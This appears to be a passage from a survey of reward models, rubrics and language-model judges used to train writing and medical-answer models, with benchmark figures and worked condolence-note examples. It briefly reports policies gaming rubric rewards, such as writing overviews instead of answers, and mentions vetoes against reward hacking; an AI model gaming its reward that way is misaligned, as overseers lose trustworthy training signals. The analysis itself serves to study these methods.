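Among untrained judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, picking the story with more votes in 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B only 58%. After training on the votes, a Bradley–Terry model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78%, as did a generative model that answered only "A" or "B". When the researchers trained the generative model to write out its reasoning first, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples, its accuracy fell to 72%.

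Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed crowd workers the stories that the Bradley–Terry model had scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the high-scoring story 56.4% of the time. The 2025 preprint gave the split as 57% to 41% and described it as a 40% disagreement rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories, so the trained model had learned something useful. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, 56.4% corresponds to a score difference of only 0.26 between the extremes of 64 stories. The average doesn't show why the difference was so small. Workers may have been split on every pair, or they may have largely agreed while the model got nearly half the pairs wrong.

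Edits give narrower evidence of quality than votes do. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models and then improved by professional writers. The edited version counts as the better one, and both versions have a quality rating from 1 to 10. Because the two versions tell much the same story, they differ mostly in phrasing. These pairs suit a model meant to catch clichés and padding, but it can't learn much about plot from them.

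To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts, then generated 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked sets of three texts: the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The writers' preferences matched the scores 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points.

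The 55% figure matters most for training because many of the drafts that GRPO compares may be within half a point of one another. At 55%, the reward would put the two drafts in the wrong order in 45% of such comparisons.

The model also performed unevenly on a benchmark of 4,729 pairs. It averaged 74.3%, but scored 99.8% on a set that compared human writing with AI imitations and 51.0% on chatbot answers that the general public had judged. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored 65.0% on the same benchmark, slightly more than OpenAI's o3. The model may therefore be judging quality partly by recognizing AI text, which is of little use for ranking a policy's drafts because an AI wrote all of them.

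*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for storytelling that was built using screenwriters' preferences. The screenwriters judged more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations but recorded only which was better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasons afterwards. Gemini assessed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. They used these examples to train a Qwen2.5 model to write an assessment before choosing. A second training stage rewarded the model for correct verdicts on the other pairs and on new ones where several commercial models agreed.

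For the test set of 500 pairs, screenwriters wrote down their own reasons. The largest version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, matched their verdicts 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same Qwen model. The training method is limited because when a screenwriter noticed something that Gemini had missed, the pair dropped out of the set with reasons, and the model could learn only from the verdict.

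The 14-point gap between the two kinds of reward model may reflect their different starting points rather than the value of written assessments. A language model can already compare two stories to some extent, whereas a new scoring layer has to be trained from scratch on the preference pairs. With LitBench's 43,827 pairs, the scalar model did just as well as the generative one.

A generative model that compares two stories also needs an extra step to turn its comparisons into rewards. Li and colleagues picked one of the policy's drafts at random as a reference, then gave each other draft +1 if the storytelling model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't. These rewards are coarse because, if the reference is the worst draft, all the others get +1 and the policy learns nothing about which of them is best.

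Reward models trained on one of these sources transfer poorly to another. When Fein and colleagues tried their Reddit-trained model on the professional edits, it picked the edited version only 47.8% of the time. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the Writing Quality Reward Model on choosing the best of four stories, and it scored 24.0%, where guessing would get 25%. Other existing scalar models scored between 15% and 50%, and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. The researchers' own scalar model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0%. Language models had proposed most of the correct answers before people checked them, which may have made the test easier for models than one based on readers' independent choices. Even so, a single score can evidently capture a good deal about story quality when the model is trained on stories.

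### A test with the errors taken out

General-purpose reward models do very well on standard tests, where one answer is often unsafe, wrong or off-topic. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do when both texts are sound. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in 2025 and contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from poetry to advertising.

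Twenty language models wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual errors, or ignored the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

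The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, whereas Ying and colleagues cite roughly 95% for such models on the objective parts of RewardBench, a standard test. Fourteen language models acting as untrained judges averaged 53.9%. The abstract contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the best generative model's score on the English pairs alone. The three generative models averaged 64.6% across both languages, and one scored only 50.3% in Chinese. The fair comparison is between the averages of 52.7% and 64.6%, which still differ by almost 12 points.

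The scalar average also has problems. One of the four models, AceMath, was built to score mathematics. Its English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out AceMath and Skywork-Gemma's English result raises the average only to 54.9%, so the main finding holds. The claim that scalar models collapse in particular genres is less certain, because it may rest on very few examples. AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, one of the most striking failures, equals two correct answers out of eleven, and nearly every model's score in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh.

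The texts also weren't matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, nevertheless describes them as length-matched. Some of the errors may also remain, since the annotators' instructions for a score of 1 mention awkward wording and even text in the wrong language.

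Other tests don't consistently favour generative models. On the writing tasks in *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar model beat a generative one, possibly because small variations in long texts distracted the generative model. Guessing would score 50% on every row of the table.

| Test | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reddit votes, Fein and colleagues | 78% | 78%, or 72% with written reasoning |
| Screenwriters' verdicts, Li and colleagues | 54.1% | 68.3% |
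| WritingPreferenceBench, averages, Ying and colleagues | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| Writing tasks, *RMGAP* | 67.7% | 62.4% |

### Errors, taste or disagreement

Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. Chakrabarty and colleagues saw a similar fall with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 93% on RewardBench but 60.5% on their writing benchmark. But scores could also be low because people disagree about what remains once the errors are gone, and no reward model can reliably predict choices that are close to random.

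The benchmark's filter gives less protection against this than it seems to. With three annotators and no ties, at least two must favour the same text, so the agreement rule excludes little. The one-point gap requirement is a stronger filter. Preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and rejected ones 1.6, which suggests that the annotators saw real differences. But selecting pairs with large gaps also selects some whose gaps arose by chance.

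Disagreement among annotators could lower a reward model's score even if the model always predicted the prevailing taste. If each of three annotators independently sides with that taste 70% of the time, their majority vote will match it on 78% of pairs, so the model would score 78%. If they side with it only 60% of the time, the model would score 65%. The maximum score would be as low as 52.7% only if the annotators chose almost at random.

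One generative model scored 81.8% on the English pairs, which also shows that the verdicts were partly predictable. Some of that score may have come from favouring length rather than quality, since the preferred English texts were 73% longer on average. In Chinese, where the preferred texts were 28% longer, the same model scored 73.3%.

So disagreement alone probably can't explain the result. Scalar models can learn some readers' taste as well as detect errors. The model trained on Reddit votes reached 78% on stories where, according to Fein and colleagues, grammatical mistakes and incoherence seldom separated losers from winners, but it still failed on the professional edits. The most likely explanation for the 52.7% is that general-purpose scalar models hadn't learned these particular annotators' taste. Disagreement probably matters more for close pairs, such as those on which professional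 writers agreed with the Writing Quality Reward Model only 55% of the time.

Researchers could settle much of this by having ten new readers judge each pair, then comparing a reward model's accuracy where readers split nine to one with its accuracy where they split six to four. Poor results on the nine-to-one pairs would be due to the model. Ying and colleagues measured agreement while training their annotators, but they don't report the figure or how well a new reader would do on the test.

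## How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric states the standards in advance, whereas a reward model has to infer them from people's choices. Chen and colleagues trace rubrics back to educational assessment and sort them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric has one overall grade, an analytic rubric has a separate grade for each dimension, such as organization or style, and an atomic rubric is a series of yes-or-no questions. Developers who train on rubrics generally use atomic ones, because a yes or a no converts directly to points.

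### Adding up the points

Suppose a developer who wants a model to write better condolence notes settles on four criteria and compares two drafts.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain note | Padded note |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Names the dead person | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers specific help | 2 | No | Yes |
| Shares a memory | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses clichés | −4 | No | Yes |

The weights show how much each criterion matters, and a negative weight marks a fault. One way to handle the fault is to reword it as something to avoid, so that a note earns 4 points for containing no clichés. The reward is then

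$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, now always positive, and $c_j$ is 1 if the note meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The plain note earns 3 + 5 + 4, or 12 points out of 14. The padded note earns 3 + 2 + 5, or 10 out of 14, so training favours the plain note.

If the developer deletes the criterion about clichés, the plain note scores 8/10, losing 2 points for the missing offer, and the padded note scores 10/10. The order reverses, and training on this pair now pushes the policy toward the padded note, clichés included. Giving the criterion a low weight would have the same effect, because the plain note wins only if the padded note loses more than 2 points for its clichés.

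*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a different convention, which subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. The plain note then gets 8/10 and the padded note 6/10. The gap is larger, but GRPO computes the same advantages under both conventions because, for this rubric, a score under this convention is always 1.4 times the score under the first, minus 0.4.

The two conventions rank notes differently only when the notes are very bad, because the second raises any negative total to zero. A clichéd note that names the dead person (3 − 4) and one that doesn't (−4) both get zero, so the policy can't learn from these scores that naming the person is better. Under the first convention, the notes get 3/14 and 0.

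### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write a rubric. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4 judges then check whether each answer meets the criteria. They don't have to decide what a good answer must contain, though they can still misjudge whether an answer contains it.

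Few developers can pay clinicians to write rubrics for tens of thousands of training prompts. Gunjal and colleagues instead used a language model, which wrote criteria based on a reference answer to each prompt and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. One prompt was about how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky, so the rubric requires the smaller dose. Without the reference answer, the model might have written a rubric that rewarded 780. But because the rubric follows the reference answer, a doctor with good reason to pick another dose would lose the points.

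*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no reference answer. Small models first write answers of varying quality, and a larger model then writes a checklist of the ways they could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers used this method to produce checklists for 130,000 prompts. When they compared checklists by hand for 50 prompts, they preferred these 56% of the time, against 38% for checklists written from the prompt alone. Seeing real drafts should help most with faults the prompt doesn't mention, such as clichés in a condolence note.

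Machine-written criteria may be too easy to meet. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, used 200 training examples to compare rubrics from three models, including GPT-5.1, with a human-revised version, which was generally stricter. Loose criteria are a particular problem for training because every draft may pass them.

### What a rubric adds to a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the points. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Their rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria and they sampled 16 answers per prompt, so the explicit method required about 120 verdicts per prompt instead of 16 ratings.

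Implicit aggregation did better overall than fixed weights, which the researchers describe as easier to interpret but potentially brittle and hard to tune. Both methods did better than giving every prompt the same four general criteria, such as being concise and containing no factual errors.

A further experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric-based runs used implicit aggregation.

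| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain 1-to-10 rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper reports that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpassed rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A good reference answer helped the judge about as much as a rubric written without one. Combining the two added about four points.

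The 1.1-point gap between the clinicians' rubrics and the best machine-written ones is too small to show that the machine-written ones were better. Doing about as well is still impressive, because clinicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have favoured the policy trained on clinicians' rubrics. But clinicians also contributed to the machine-written rubrics, through the ideal answers that licensed clinicians had vetted for 4,203 of HealthBench's prompts. The result therefore suggests that experts can contribute good answers instead of criteria, but it doesn't show that training can do without experts.

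Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different sizes and compared rubric-guided ratings with plain ones. The rubric raised the policy's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, a negligible 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain was largest with the smallest judge, but it didn't shrink steadily as judge size increased.

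In a separate check, judges of several sizes rated 3,027 clinician-approved answers and versions that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped every judge prefer the approved answer, and small judges again improved the most. This task is easier than ranking a policy's drafts, because one answer in each pair had a fault added on purpose.

Other tests varied the rubric. The full rubric gave a HealthBench score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, which is surprising after the condolence example. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble foreseeing which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes may be too vague to catch them.

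The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. According to the paper, pitfalls describe something to avoid, so an answer earns points by meeting them. But the instructions for writing medical rubrics required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A judge that took "Does not mention the risks of overcorrection" literally would mark it as met when an answer left the risks out, and the formula would add points for the omission.

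### Faults that other points can't buy back

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. The table compares two hypothetical answers under the bicarbonate rubric, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for explicit aggregation. The first answer works through the calculation carefully and recommends all 780 mEq at once. The second recommends 150 mEq, briefly explains why a full correction is risky, and stops. The table assumes that the judge credits the first answer's arithmetic.

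| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, worked out | Safe dose, in brief |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
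| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Total out of 5.3** | | **2.7** | **2.6** |

The answer with the risky dose scores 0.1 higher. Giving the dose more weight would reverse the ranking, but adding more easy points to the rubric could reverse it again.

A veto removes the trade altogether. *CARE* (2026) writes it as a product:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{k} s_k$$

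Here *r* is the ordinary rubric score, and each $s_k$ is 1 if the answer respects a hard constraint and 0 if it violates it. One violation makes the whole reward zero. *CARE* applies this veto only to constraints that it adds to guard against reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, applies it to every pitfall, so a confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and the other criteria.

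With a veto on the dose, the careful but risky answer gets zero and the brief one keeps its 2.6 points. A veto on every essential criterion would give both answers zero, because the brief one never states the formula. So developers have to separate the criteria that make an answer unacceptable if it fails them from those that are only very important. Vetoes can also remove the score differences that GRPO needs, because if every draft violates the constraint, they all get zero, even if some are much better in other ways.

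*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rubicon, a system that departs from summing the criteria in several ways, including vetoes. Its criteria can have several score levels, not just yes or no. One veto gives a null score to any answer that praises itself or opens by praising the user's question, whatever its merits.

Rubicon also uses saturation, which makes further improvement on one criterion worth less once its score is high enough. Suppose one note scores 5 for its memory and 1 for its tone, and another scores 3 for both. A plain sum gives each note 6. If every point above 3 counts for half, the first note drops to 5 and the second stays at 6, so the policy gains less by perfecting the memory and neglecting the tone. Other adjustments make one criterion's value depend on another, or widen the differences between high-scoring answers.

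The researchers built more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and used them to train the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples. Its average on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, rose from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much vetoes or saturation contributed.

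Different kinds of rubric also conflicted in training, and no way of adding up the points would fix that. A version of the model trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, and one trained only on instruction-following lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues therefore trained in stages, first on instruction-following and then on creative work.

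### Letting programs check what they can

Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. For example, code can check whether an answer recommends 150 mEq, and it can compare numbers more reliably than a language model can.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* has a model write a program to check a criterion whenever the model is highly confident that code can do so exactly. The program's score, 0 or 100, is then averaged with the judge's. Averaging is cautious because the program may have bugs, but it also weakens the check. If a user asks for three commas and the program finds two, the program gives the answer 0, but a score of 90 from the judge still raises the average to 45.

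In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, and assigned each criterion to a program or a judge. For a program's criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a position in the image. The program alone then decides the result by comparing that value with the correct one. For the remaining criteria, a judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

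The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reporting what the answer contains. Neither model sees the image, because a judge that can work out the solution might give credit for something the answer never stated. The researchers also rule out checks where code only confirms a model's opinion. For example, they wouldn't let a model decide whether an answer correctly places a man in a red hat beside a bicycle, then have code check that the model said "true".

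Some checks produce scores too close together to be useful. A text transcription with one mistake and another with ten may both match the original by more than 90%. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch the scores for each criterion within a group of drafts, so that 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They also set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Together, these rules can be harsh, because stretching can turn high scores into partial passes. A draft that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria gets zero if another draft in this group scores 0.99 on both.

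On 15 benchmarks, the method beat training on verifiable rewards alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of the three training sets. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates both scores. The comparison also combines the effects of program checks, stretching and the rule for essential criteria. The researchers' separate audits of the scoring are better evidence for the checks themselves. In those audits, checking by program and hiding information reduced the number of failed answers that wrongly received credit.

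A judge would still have to score most of the condolence rubric, since no program can check whether "he always saved me the window seat" is a memory worth sharing.

### Weighting a criterion by what it reveals

A criterion affects GRPO only if the drafts differ on it, and often they don't. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 52% and 81% of criteria in the rubric datasets it examined received the same verdict for every draft in a group.

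*RuACT* (2026) splits a criterion that every draft passes. A model proposes finer criteria from the prompt and the original criterion, without seeing the drafts. "Shares a memory" might become "describes a particular occasion" or "shows what the person was like". The method keeps up to three that only some of the current drafts meet, and divides the original criterion's weight between that criterion and the new ones. Fine distinctions can then affect training without making memories count for more of the score than the developer intended.

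Yazdani and colleagues instead replace the points. Item response theory, which they borrow from educational testing, treats some exam questions as harder than others and some as better at separating strong students from weak ones. In their version the drafts are the students and the criteria are the questions. Each draft has an unknown quality *z*, and each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The chance that the draft meets the criterion is

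$$P = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A draft whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. If *a* is 2, a draft one unit better has a 98% chance and a draft one unit worse has a 2% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 69% and 31%, so the verdict says much less about the draft.

The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts on a draft, starting from the assumption that most drafts are near average. Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth equal points, both with difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has 0.5. One draft meets only the first criterion, and another meets only the second. Adding up the points gives both drafts the same score. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, the item response model gives the first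 draft about +0.36 and the second about −0.36.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording and the prompt, and is trained further on new verdicts as the policy changes. This reward does not use the developer's weights, which is a serious drawback for some rubrics because a criterion can be very important yet a poor indicator of overall quality. If otherwise good and bad drafts are equally likely to get the dead man's name wrong, the model would give that mistake little weight, even though it would matter a great deal to his widow.

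The method also assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, so a better draft is more likely to meet each one. This assumption suits a physics problem better than a condolence note, where an extra memory may make the note warmer but less concise. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one measure of quality.

The results are mixed. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average across four datasets than it did after ordinary training on rubric points. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly reflect luck.

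The reduction in judging may be more useful. The method estimates in advance how much each criterion would reveal about the current drafts, so it can send the judge only the most informative criteria. When trained with half the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of its result from ordinary training on the full rubric. On the two datasets where the researchers measured time, each training step took 24% to 29% less time than with full judging.

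### Whether taste can be itemized

All these methods assume that a person's sense of quality can be divided into parts without distorting it. Teachers face a similar choice between analytic scoring, which grades an essay's ideas, organization and style separately, and holistic scoring, which gives the essay one grade. A defender of holistic scoring can accept every separate grade and still reject the total, because the value of one part may depend on the others. In a condolence note, a memory of a drunken holiday might delight a widow if it came from her husband's oldest friend and appall her if it came from his accountant. A weighted sum gives the memory 5 points in both notes. Rubicon's adjustments can link two criteria, but only if someone has foreseen the link.

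Rubicon also unintentionally illustrates the problem. Huang and colleagues wrote a rubric for a plain narrative style with short sentences, restrained emotion, concrete detail and no clichés. To show its effect, they asked their trained model when in its life it had felt most alive. It described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with a body that was "a symphony of ache" and a mountain that was "a companion in the act of becoming". The researchers present this as more human than the original model's reply, which began by explaining that it had no such experiences. The trained model's answer has plenty of sensory detail, as the rubric required, but hardly anyone would call it plain. Each criterion sounds right, but in this example, at least, the rubric didn't produce the intended style.

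Psychologists have found that itemizing can also distort people's own judgements. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts'. Students who first analysed the reasons for their feelings agreed less with the experts than students who only rated the jams. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching account of the experiment, the researchers thought that looking for reasons had drawn the students' attention to features easy to notice but irrelevant.

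A second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, comes closer to using a rubric. Some students analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither. If rubric writers behave like these students, they will list what they can easily put into words, and training will reward the policy for supplying it.

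The students were entitled to their own taste in jam, so moving away from the experts wasn't necessarily a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about reasons might even produce better-informed preferences. But they argue that people often choose well without being asked to analyse their reasons, and they found that people who had done so were later less satisfied with their choices.

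The jam study is only indirect evidence against rubrics. Its students were novices who had to think of reasons on the spot, whereas a good rubric comes from people who know the subject and can test their criteria on examples. The study used experts as the standard of comparison, so it doesn't show whether giving reasons would have made the experts' judgements worse. It also didn't test judge models, and there is direct evidence that a written list can help them. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, rubrics made judge models more likely to prefer the clinician-approved answer, though those tests involved medical answers with planted faults, not matters of taste.

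People disagree about taste with or without a rubric, but a rubric shows where they disagree. Suppose two readers give the same verdict on every criterion in the condolence rubric, but one thinks avoiding clichés should be worth 4 points and the other thinks it should be worth 1. The first scores the plain note 12/14 and the padded note 10/14. The second scores them 9/11 and 10/11. If they had given only overall grades, the developer would know only that they preferred different notes. With the rubric, the developer can see that they disagree only about the weight of one criterion.

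Separate verdicts on each criterion also show where graders disagree. The copy-editors in the slop study agreed much more about factual errors than about tone, so a developer could keep the criterion for factual errors and either rewrite the one for tone or give it to more graders. The 1961 essay study had only overall grades, so its researchers had to infer what each group of readers valued.

A rubric can only expose disagreement about what it lists. A note that named the dead man, offered to do the shopping, recalled a day at the beach and avoided every cliché would score 14/14, but it could still hurt his widow if he had gone to the beach with someone else. The researchers who made the 130,000 checklists met a milder version of this problem when their models began to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a criterion to every list, with the maximum weight,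 that the response should address the request directly and suit its context, which reintroduced holistic judgement as one of the items.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria but returns only one number. This did better than adding up points in Gunjal and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't record which criteria an answer lost marks on. A developer who wants to see and correct disagreements also has to collect a separate verdict on each criterion, even if the policy trains on the single rating.

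## Language models as judges

Paying people for a separate verdict on every criterion would cost far too much, so developers usually use a language model instead. A judge model needs no special training. It reads an instruction, an answer and often a criterion, then writes a verdict one token at a time, just as the policy wrote the answer.

### One judging call

Suppose the criterion is "Shares a memory" and the draft condolence note contains the line "he always saved me the window seat". The developer's software inserts the criterion and the note into a fixed template and sends it to the judge. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve through feedback, prints a complete template for judging one criterion against a record of an agent's actions. The judge can answer "satisfied", "violated" or, if the relevant situation never arose, "not applicable". The template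 includes an instruction not to guess whether the agent ultimately succeeded, since a judge that assumed success might excuse mistakes along the way.

The judge has to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with its verdict and a one-sentence reason. For a violation, it also gives the step number and quotes the offending passage exactly. A program can then search the record for that passage to detect invented quotes.

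The template puts the verdict before the reason. Unless the judge model reasons privately first, its explanation can't influence the verdict, only justify it afterward.

A developer can turn verdicts into a reward with a toolkit such as the open-source one released with *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). By default, it makes a separate call to each judge for each criterion. The judge answers MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS and cites its evidence in a sentence or two, but this explanation doesn't affect the score. To compute the score, the software adds up the weighted verdicts, subtracting penalties, and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone.

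The scoring software needs a rule for CANNOT_ASSESS. Suppose the note names the dead man (3 out of 3 points), offers no help (0 out of 2) and avoids clichés, but the judge can't tell whether the window-seat line is about him. If the software skips the 5-point memory criterion, the note scores 3/5, or 0.6. If it counts the criterion as zero, the note scores 3/10, or 0.3. Skipping the criterion therefore gives a note too vague to assess a higher score than one that plainly contains no memory.

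Judges are less precise on graded scales than on yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. An error of one level may be harmless in a report on average quality, but it can reverse the ranking of two similar drafts.

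### What each choice costs

The number of calls depends on how the developer sets up the judging. The table assumes 16 drafts for one prompt and a rubric with eight criteria.

| Method | Judging calls |
|---|---:|
| Rate each draft once, with all the criteria in view | 16 |
| Compare each draft with one chosen draft, in both orders | 30 |
| Compare every pair of drafts, in one order | 120 |
| Check each criterion separately | 128 |
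| Compare every pair of drafts, in both orders | 240 |
| Check each criterion separately, with three judges | 384 |

A call costs more when it includes two drafts to compare or produces a long explanation. A comparison can distinguish between two drafts that would both score 7 out of 10, but its result also depends on which draft comes first. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion by default because this keeps the judge's rating of a note's warmth from affecting its rating on clichés.

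A reference answer helped the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments. It adds little to the cost of a call, but someone has to write it. A condolence note has no single right version, so a judge comparing a good draft with a reference might mark it down for choosing a different memory.

Developers can also show the judge a few answers that people have marked. With five such examples, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human graders on chemistry exam answers rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of its 819 verdicts, 54 changed to agree with the human graders and 32 changed to disagree. An older and much smaller model, which earlier researchers had trained specifically on this kind of grading, reached 86.8%.

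Panels of judges help only if their members are good enough. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so using the best judge alone would be better. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar result with a panel of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B. The panel gave the exact reference label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone and 19.4% for Llama. Asking Gemini the same question up to five times and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 points. They ran each setup only once, so the small differences may be noise.

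Even two capable judges can disagree often. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked AI-written research reports against 931 criteria, they agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Gemini was more generous, giving OpenAI's research system an average of 0.771 compared with Claude's 0.620. A constant gap in scores wouldn't affect GRPO, but disagreements over particular criteria would. The two judges disagreed most often on criteria that called for critical analysis, where their verdicts differed 27.9% of the time.

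### A training run with $12 of judging

Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a policy, the small model Qwen3-4B, on Autorubric's scores. They used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, for which experts had written about seven criteria each, and trained on four-fifths of them. They made five passes through these prompts, sampling eight answers to each prompt per pass, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The roughly 95,000 verdicts cost about $12, which would have paid one copy-editor in the slop study to read one or two articles.

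On the 81 prompts left out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. But the researchers tested ten versions of the policy on those prompts and reported the best one, which probably inflates the gain. Most of the improvement was on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

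To see whether the gain depended on the judge, they generated new answers from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The difference shrank to 0.023, and its confidence interval included zero. The trained model may have learned to produce answers that Gemini in particular scores highly, or the first result may have been partly luck. The check can't separate these explanations because both the answers and the judge had changed, and 81 prompts are too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

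### Kimi K2 as its own judge

A developer can also use the model being trained as its own judge. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with its model K2. Moonshot first trained K2 on preference data so that it could judge competently. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 then wrote several responses to each prompt and ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

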